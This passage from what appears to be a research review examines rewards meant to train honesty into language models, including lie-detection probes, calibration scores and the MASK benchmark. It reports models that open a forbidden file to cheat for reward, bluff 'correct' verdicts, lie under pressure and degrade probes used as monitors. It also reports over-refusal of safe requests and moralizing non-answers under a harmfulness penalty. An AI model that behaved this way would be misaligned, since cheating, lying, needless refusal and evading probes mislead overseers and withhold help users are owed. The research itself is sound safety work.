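To stop such lying from increasing the expected reward, the detector has to catch a third of all lies when $m = 1$, but only about 9% when $m = 0.2$. If $m$ is zero, an undetected lie earns no more than the truth, so training doesn't favor replacing honest answers with lies. But for any positive $m$, a policy that can reliably produce undetected lies still earns more reward by lying.

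Nanda makes the same point more generally, arguing that training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. If defeating the probe is the only route, the probe has to be very robust, but if good behaviour also earns a high reward, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn.

Most proposed probe rewards are in this second position, since no one intends to reward lying. They may still reward it by accident, because $m$ is above zero if another part of the reward favours impressive or agreeable answers and false answers are easier to make impressive. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes a coding task in which a model can earn reward by cheating, although nothing rewards deception as such. Obfuscation appeared there too, but a strong enough KL penalty combined with a strong enough detector penalty reliably produced honest policies. So Cundy and Gleave's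 85% does not predict the result of using an ordinary probe reward, but the conditions they found to favour honesty are still relevant.

### Goodfire's comparison

Fel and colleagues compared all three designs on a version of the number puzzle Countdown. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a file containing the target and told it not to open it. The task reward depended only on solving the puzzle, so attempts that cheated could earn it too. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

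The researchers then fitted probes to detect the forbidden action and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. For the frozen design, they used a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, instead of a copy of the policy. All three designs nearly eliminated cheating, and the policies solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly by the end of training.

The designs had very different effects on the probe itself. A second experiment trained two models not to give harmful answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its refusal behaviour. The table shows how well an original probe, fitted before training, still worked on each trained model. Countdown figures are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions, where 0.5 is chance), and the others are AUROC:

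| Use of the score | Countdown | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frozen model | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Current model, no gradient through the score | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Current model, gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The original probe stayed largely reliable unless a gradient passed through its score. In the harmfulness experiment, the runs with and without a gradient also used different kinds of detector, so Fel and colleagues ran a control in which the detector from the gradient runs supplied only a reward. The original probe's AUROC was then 0.84 to 0.86, so the gradient is more likely than the kind of detector to have made the probe less reliable.

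Refitted probes recovered the information in both experiments. On Countdown, a new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every trained model. On harmfulness, a new linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, even where a gradient had passed through the original probe. But in some image-classification runs with a different kind of penalty, even a new nonlinear probe failed, which may mean the model had stopped representing the property.

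The researchers measured these accuracies on text that the trained models did not write. They ran existing answers and action logs through each trained model and applied the probes to the resulting activations. The test shows that the trained models still distinguish familiar examples of the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about any new text the models have learned to produce.

The change in behaviour carried over to another task. Fel and colleagues gave the Countdown models chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of games and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. The probe-trained models opened it in at most 0.4% of games. Of these, the model trained with the frozen scorer solved the most puzzles honestly, at 71%.

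### Useless text with a good score

On Countdown, the policy also had to solve puzzles to earn its reward. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe's score was the whole reward, apart from a KL penalty. With the frozen scorer, the harmfulness of the models' answers fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trained models refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, up from about 2% before training.

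With longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were of little use. The frozen copy prevented changes to the activations behind the score, but the policy could still produce worthless text that scored well. Similarly, a model rewarded only for calibration can score well by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence.

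Empty answers contain no lies, so a model rewarded for passing a dishonesty probe could learn to give them. The reward therefore also needs a term for answering the question.

### Training through a probe for dishonesty

Passing a gradient through the score may still be worthwhile if it changes behaviour enough. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models this way, with a KL penalty but no other reward. In their experiments on harmful answers, training against a fixed probe reduced the probe penalty to zero, but most of the harmful behaviour remained. Updating the probe after every step improved the behaviour substantially.

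They also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, updating the probes throughout. The probes learned from examples in which a model had instructions to deceive. The researchers tested the result on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs:

| Probes used in training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
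| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| A set of 16 nonlinear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| A set of linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

This is the most direct evidence that a probe-based objective can train honesty as well as truthfulness. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model disputed the premise and offered to help structure an argument. The trained model's general abilities stayed about the same, and its answers remained coherent.

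The scores are probably somewhat optimistic because, for each set of probes, the researchers reported the training step that scored best on these same 100 prompts. They considered only steps that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. With so few prompts, the differences between types of probe could also be partly chance.

New linear probes fitted to the selected models detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. Nanda expects regular refitting to make the training more effective, but suspects it could also produce models on which probes in general don't work. A developer could then no longer fit a useful new probe after training. Libon and colleagues' models show no sign of this problem.

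This reassurance may not hold for longer or stronger training. When Fel and colleagues ran a similar method for 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC for harmfulness fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. But when they repeatedly removed one property from the activations of a small artificial network, frequent refitting left linear probes unable to detect it, although a nonlinear probe still could. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in large language models.

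### Probe-filtered training

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a frozen copy and a frozen probe to reduce a milder fault. Reasoning models often keep deriving an answer they have already reached. To label such steps, they cut off each piece of reasoning at every step and asked the model for its answer immediately. They counted every step after the first correct answer as unnecessary, so the labels relied on reference answers or test cases.

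The fitted probe then filtered outputs in GRPO. If the probe's average score for an output was above a threshold, the program set that output's reward and advantage to zero, even when the final answer was right.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of outputs after ordinary GRPO and 7.6% after filtered training. To check for obfuscation, Parekh and Goyal made new labels by the same cut-off method and compared them with the frozen probe's scores. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training, which is surprisingly high because it had reached only 0.928 on held-out data when the researchers first fitted it. The later test may have contained clearer cases.

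Other evidence supports this. A new probe, fitted to the trained policy's own activations, gave similar rates to the frozen one (29.0% and 6.9%). GPT-4.1, which saw neither the probe's scores nor the labels, judged 49% of outputs free of such padding after ordinary training and 73% after filtered training. A second judge found the ordinary model's output more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs, a much smaller advantage for the filtered model. At the end of training, the filtered model solved 24 of the 131 test problems and the ordinary one solved 28. Each condition had only one training run, so a gap of four problems is weak evidence about whether the filter reduces accuracy.

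This is a favourable case for a probe reward because the policy could easily satisfy the filter by stopping once it had the answer, without losing the reward for being right. Admitting ignorance or giving unwelcome news may lower other parts of a model's reward, so the result doesn't transfer directly to lying.

### Held-out probes, new probes and checks on behaviour

A developer can keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model that wrote toxic replies to 23% of toxic comments. They sampled five replies per comment, ranked them by toxicity, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic. The ranking came from a text classifier, from one probe or from ten probes. They then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training,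 of two held-out probes and of two new probes fitted to the trained model:

| Source of the ranking | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Toxicity stayed easy to detect after training on the probes' rankings but was harder to detect after training on the text classifier's rankings, which involved no probe. Internal signals can therefore weaken during training that never uses them, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports drift with and without a detector penalty. Developers who rely on a probe for monitoring should recheck it after any substantial training. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and warn that the results are noisy, so the ordering of the three methods is uncertain.

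They also tried supervised fine-tuning with a gradient through the probe. Afterward, the training probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning, while new probes reached 0.97. The benefit was small, with 35% of replies toxic compared with 38%. They conclude that a large collection of probes adds little when a developer can fit a new one.

Fel and colleagues arrange the possible checks by how much of the original monitor they keep:

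1. Apply the original probe to the trained model.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a new nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Fit a probe at a different layer.
5. Have a separate model judge the text.

If the first check fails and the second succeeds, as happened on Countdown when the gradient passed through the score, the developer has lost a monitor but can replace it. If the first four fail, the model may no longer represent the property, or it may represent it in a way that none of the probes can detect. The developer can then tell whether the problem has gone away only from the model's behaviour.

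New probes also need new labels, so researchers need an external truth check after training even if the reward didn't use one. The labelled set has to include examples of dishonesty, which become rare if training works. Researchers can reuse old examples, as both Fel and colleagues and Libon and colleagues did, but these may not resemble any lies the trained model would tell.

Preventing damage to the internal signal is safer than repairing it afterward. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on relevant data, training on fixed pairs where possible, applying a strong KL penalty toward an honest reference model, and monitoring with separate detectors that weren't used for labelling. They also found that many lies from one deceptive policy scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies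 but would also have raised more false alarms.

None of these probes would show that a model has become useless, so developers also have to test ordinary abilities, count refusals of reasonable requests and read samples of the output. They also need a separate behavioural test for honesty. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, GPT-4o could recognize a lie because the conversation contained the truth, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time. When a model lies about something that only it has learned, the judge has no such record. It has to compare the statement with the model's answers in neutral conditions, as MASK does, and the comparison is only as reliable as those answers.

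## Belief, truth and verifier error: which reward targets honesty

The reward may favour something other than honesty even if training leaves a model's internal signals intact. The rewards differ most clearly when the model's belief, the facts and the verifier's verdict don't all agree.

### Four cases that separate honesty from truthfulness

Suppose the bridge in the earlier examples actually opened in 1934.

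| Case | Honest? | RLVR | RLCR | Agreement among samples | Probe for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error: the model believes 1932 and says so, and the verifier rejects it | Yes | 0 | A penalty that grows with confidence | Pays if most samples agree | No penalty |
| Rejected truth: the model believes 1934 and says so, but the verifier has the wrong date | Yes | 0 | A penalty that grows with confidence | Pays if most samples agree | No penalty |
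| Accepted lie: the model believes 1934 but says 1932, which the verifier wrongly accepts | No | 1 | Up to 1, at full confidence | Pays if most samples repeat the lie | A penalty |
| Consistent falsehood: the model says 1932 in every sample, and the verifier rejects it | Only if it believes 1932 | 0 | A penalty that grows with confidence | Full reward | A penalty only if it doesn't believe 1932 |

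RLVR, RLCR and a reward for calibrated wording all depend only on the verifier's verdict, so they treat the sincere error and the rejected truth alike. Only the probe for lying, if it works as intended, gives the right result for honesty in every case.

Many probes fitted to one kind of deception don't reliably detect another. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, lies told while playing a role, and statements that contradict the model's own belief. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind it was fitted to. When the probes fitted to instructed lies were tested on statements that contradict belief, their AUROC ranged from 0.15 to 0.75, depending on the model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.15 usually rates lies as more honest than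 honest statements, so a reward based on it would encourage lying.

One possible reason is that the probes detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In Kumar's data, the model gave the right answer in 29 to 41% of the examples that instructed it to lie, and the probes flagged these examples as readily as real lies.

Lies that nobody requested may be better data for training lie-detection probes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with uninstructed lies it told in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.918 for the reverse.

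### What a Brier score teaches when the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose the verifier rejects a share $a$ of true claims and accepts a share $b$ of false ones. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true, the verifier accepts it with probability

$$q = p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$$

The training program scores the model's confidence against the verdict alone, so the average Brier penalty depends on $q$ instead of $p$ and is lowest when the model states $c=q$. With $p=0.9$, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, the best stated confidence is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. A model that honestly states 90% receives an average penalty about 0.03 higher per answer than one that states 73%, the probability that the verifier accepts the answer.

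The formula is equivalent to $q=b+(1-a-b)\,p$, which here is $0.1+0.7p$. The model would state 80% for a claim that is certainly true and 10% for one that is certainly false. It would state the real probability only for claims with a one-in-three chance of being true. If the errors are random, the damage is limited, because more probable claims still get higher confidence and anyone who knows the error rates can recover 0.9 from 0.73 by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7.

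The training program can apply the same correction to the verdicts by replacing each verdict $z$ with $(z-b)/(1-a-b)$. An acceptance then counts as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14, and the corrected verdicts average $p$ again. RLCR's reward equals $2cz-c^2$, so substituting the corrected verdict for $z$ restores the original average of $2cp-c^2$, which peaks at $c=p$. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this correction on a plain correctness reward with the same two error rates. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the correction beat training on the uncorrected verdicts and came close to training on clean ones.

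Systematic errors are harder to fix because the error rates vary from topic to topic. Suppose an outdated source makes the verifier reject 90% of true claims about bridges and accept 10% of false ones. Then $a+b=1$ and $q$ is 0.1 for every claim about bridges. A model that can recognize questions about bridges will learn to state 10% confidence even in claims it has good reason to believe. If $a+b$ is above 1, the most probable claims get the lowest confidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a matching result by Rad and colleagues (2026) for correctness rewards, which is that GRPO learns in the wrong direction exactly when the verifier accepts a larger share of false answers than of true ones.

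A calibration term doesn't remove the incentive to lie to such a verifier. Suppose the model is 90% sure the answer is 1934, but has learned that the verifier accepts 1932 90% of the time and 1934 only 10% of the time. Under RLCR, answering 1932 with 90% confidence earns 0.81 on average, while answering 1934 earns at most 0.01 on average. The reward is the same whether the model comes to believe the answers the verifier accepts or only learns to give them.

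### A checker that can confirm only one verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov's own experiments use a verifier with an extreme systematic error. In one task, a model judges whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests can't confirm "correct", because they may miss a bug, so the model receives a fixed reward for that answer without any check. On a buggy program, the model can therefore bluff by answering "correct" and always be rewarded, whereas "buggy" is rewarded only if the model finds a working counterexample.

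In the notation above, the reward accepts every claim that a program is correct, so $a=0$, $b=1$ and $q=1$ for every $p$. A Brier score that used this acceptance as its label would train the model to report full confidence even when it doubted that the program was correct.

Let $u$ be the payment for the unchecked verdict, $r$ the payment for a confirmed counterexample, and $s$ the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. GRPO compares answers within a group, so on a buggy program it favours bluffing when $u$ is greater than $sr$. Honest attempts should survive when

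$$\frac{sr}{u}>1$$

One of the code models started with $s=0.735$. With $u=0.3$, a confirmed counterexample has to pay more than 0.41.

This comparison leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict. Because all the programs share the model's parameters, learning to say "correct" about good programs makes the model say it more often about buggy ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step increases honest verdicts when

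$$\frac{\tilde{s}\,r}{u}>1+\kappa$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the success rate weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and weakens as the model's verdicts on those programs become consistent.

They tested this on seven combinations of model and task, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four used logic problems about whether a statement follows from given rules, two used code, and one tested abstention on school mathematics. No run with $sr/u$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the problems where bluffing is rewarded.

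Some runs that started with $sr/u$ slightly below 1 also recovered, because the checker rewards only valid attempts, which makes the model better at them. If $s$ rises fast enough, honest attempts become worthwhile before they disappear, which is the race in the paper's title. A control lottery rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On the easier logic task with $sr/u=0.95$, all four runs with the checker recovered, ending with 68 to 85% honest verdicts, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

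For the two code models, the payment ratio affected the verdicts on both kinds of program. The table gives the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, then the share of correct programs that it called correct:

| $sr/u$ | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
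| 2 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
| 3 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

Raising the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 1.25, both models at first almost stopped reporting bugs, and they were still recovering when training ended. At 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern fits the theory's prediction that false bug reports begin to spread at a ratio of about 2.2.

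A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only verdicts that a checker can confirm. This was possible on the logic problems, and models trained this way gave at least 90% honest verdicts throughout. Starting with a large reward and then reducing it also helped. On the harder logic task, these models stayed at least 67% honest at a reward ratio where models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

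### What a probe read after the collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty by comparing verdicts with the facts, so they are measuring truthfulness in the sense used here. A model that called every program buggy would score 100%. To show that the collapsed models were bluffing, Bottman and Oblomkov needed evidence of what those models still represented.

A linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning classified logic problems by whether the statement followed from the rules. The same probe, unchanged, still separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten models that had collapsed on the easier logic task, although these models now answered that nearly every statement followed.

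However, the probe's original cutoff no longer worked. It classified 55 to 98% of the statements that don't follow as following, in line with the models' false answers. On models that stayed honest or recovered, it was still 91 to 99.6% accurate. A monitor with a fixed cutoff would therefore have missed most of the bluffing, but one recalibrated on fresh examples could have caught it.

The researchers conclude that these models stopped reporting the truth but still represented it. The result rules out the possibility that training had erased the distinction between true and false answers. It is weaker evidence that the models still believed the right answer, because their activations had also moved toward the false one.

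### What each kind of reward offers

External checks can correct a sincere false belief, which no measure of honesty can do. Probes for lying don't detect such errors, and agreement rewards strengthen them. If a user needs to know when the bridge opened, a wrong date is no more useful because the model believes it. External checks can also make a model more capable, as the comparison with the lottery shows.

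Rewards for stated confidence also encourage a model to give uncertain answers and say how sure it is. When a model is 40% sure of an answer, bluffing earns the highest expected reward under RLVR, and not answering earns the highest under a one-point penalty for mistakes. Under RLCR, the model does best by giving the answer with 40% confidence, which is useful to someone who can check the date.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention experiment, the model solved about 70% of the school mathematics problems when it answered. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, it should keep answering as long as the penalty for a mistake is below about 2.3 points. When the penalty was around 9, it learned to say it didn't know on almost every problem, including those it could solve.

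The two advantages are compatible, since RLCR needs an external check to score the model's confidence. But RLCR is only as good as that check. When a verifier has systematic errors, a developer would gain more from fixing the verifier than from using a better scoring rule.

### Does stated confidence match internal confidence?

Researchers can test a model's honesty about uncertainty by comparing what it states with an internal measure of its confidence. They call a good match "faithful calibration", as distinct from calibration against the facts.

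A model's stated confidence usually matches its internal confidence poorly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models on ten tasks. On the eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. It was somewhat higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. The instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated against the facts, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191.

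Part of the problem is that many models hardly vary their stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When stated confidence barely changes, its correlation with another measure can't be high, so a low correlation needn't mean that the model is concealing a specific doubt.

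It is also unclear which internal measure to trust. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared this with three estimates of its internal confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave these averages:

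| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.55 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.61 |
| Confidence from repeated samples of each step | 0.70 |
| Confidence from token probabilities weighted by hidden states | 0.82 |
| Share of final answers that were right | 0.11 |

The wording was about right by the token measure and much too cautious by the hidden-state measure. Neither gap should be taken literally, because the measures use different scales. The token measure, for example, divides a raw score by 8. A reward for matching one measure could therefore reduce the match with another. Even if the wording understated the model's confidence, it may still have misled readers, because the model was so rarely right.

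*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events with a form of RLVR. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe fitted to past outcomes cut ECE from 0.093 to 0.044. But AUROC was about 0.76 for both the probe and the stated confidence, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated confidence might have improved calibration about as much.

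The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with no special forecasting training, are better evidence of unstated knowledge. The probe's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the model's stated confidence. The probe kept its advantage when the researchers removed examples in which the reasoning revealed the answer or a probability.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether calibration training closes the gap. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a method that updates the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, then tested it on competition problems. A probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best measure that didn't use a probe. The stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe after the researchers recalibrated it (0.125 against 0.143). This suggests a model can learn to state sensible confidence on average while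 its activations contain further information about individual answers.

### Training stated confidence to match the model's own

A reward can also target faithful calibration directly. Liu and colleagues' method rewards a model for stating confidence scores that match the consistency of its samples. The model also predicts how well its scores match that consistency. Among outputs with above-average matches, training gives more weight to those for which this prediction was accurate.

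They measured the match on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the similar scale that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes, wording that has no relation to confidence scores 0.5. These are averages over ten tasks:

| Model | Match with its own consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, same rewards without the second judgement | 0.51 | 59% |
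| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, with a prompt about uncertainty | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt about uncertainty | 0.70 | 78% |

More recent models may do better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the comparison shows that an accurate model doesn't necessarily report its confidence faithfully. The method used a single set of questions about obscure facts for training, and it also worked on mathematics and science. But simpler training may fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a planned attempt to make Gemma 3 4B state its self-consistency didn't work, although a variant devised afterwards did.

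This reward's weakness is that it uses consistency in place of belief. A model that tells the same lie in every sample, with full confidence, would get a perfect faithfulness score, and the smaller accuracy rewards would discourage the lie only if the verifier detected it.

Developers can also correct a model's stated confidence after training, without using a reward, at least if they have access to the model's activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and then changes its activations so that the stated confidence matches that estimate. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

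### Honesty under pressure to lie

Unlike most of these tests, the MASK benchmark gives the model a reason to lie. In each of its 1,500 examples, a prompt pressures the model to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was true.

Among ten prominent models from early 2025, Ren and colleagues found lies in 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest rate, and 63% for Grok 2, the highest. The trend across 27 models is more informative than the results for these ten, which are now well out of date. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty), so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the decline in honesty.

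MASK misses some dishonesty because it doesn't count omissions and checks only one fact per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a model that wrote on behalf of a church with a rodent problem. MASK recorded no lie because the model didn't lie about the one fact being tested, whether the staff knew, even though it invented other details, such as a claim that the church was working with pest control. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between lying on MASK and how often models faked compliance with harmful requests. The comparison covered few models, but it suggests that honesty in one setting may not predict honesty in another.

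Some interventions improve MASK scores. Libon and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B's score by training against probes for dishonesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting its activations during generation. Both methods act on an internal signal related to lying, not on confidence.

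OpenAI has tried training honesty as a separate task. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how researchers trained GPT-5 to report its own violations of the company's safety policy. In a quarter of cases, the model performed its task as usual, but the training applied only to the report. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who worked on the project, note that the quality of an ordinary response mixes correctness, completeness, honesty and style. When one score covers all four, a persuasive falsehood may lose points for dishonesty but regain them on the other three. Training on a separate report reduces this conflict between honesty and the other qualities.

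It is not yet known whether calibration training helps under pressure. The main experiments with RLCR and Rewarding Doubt used trivia, mathematics, medical and similar questions, which gave the model no reason to hide its answer. A model that has learned to report its confidence accurately might continue to do so in other settings. But even without pressure, models trained with RLCR often reported inconsistent confidence on unfamiliar datasets, and a request to mislead the public differs more from a trivia question than those datasets did.

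MASK alone couldn't show whether calibration training makes a model more honest. It classes noncommittal answers as evasion rather than lying, so a calibration-trained model could improve its score just by hedging more. A better test would ask for the model's confidence in the same fact with and without pressure, before and after calibration training. If the model states 95% in a neutral conversation and 60% when its employer would prefer doubt, it has misreported its belief without contradicting it.
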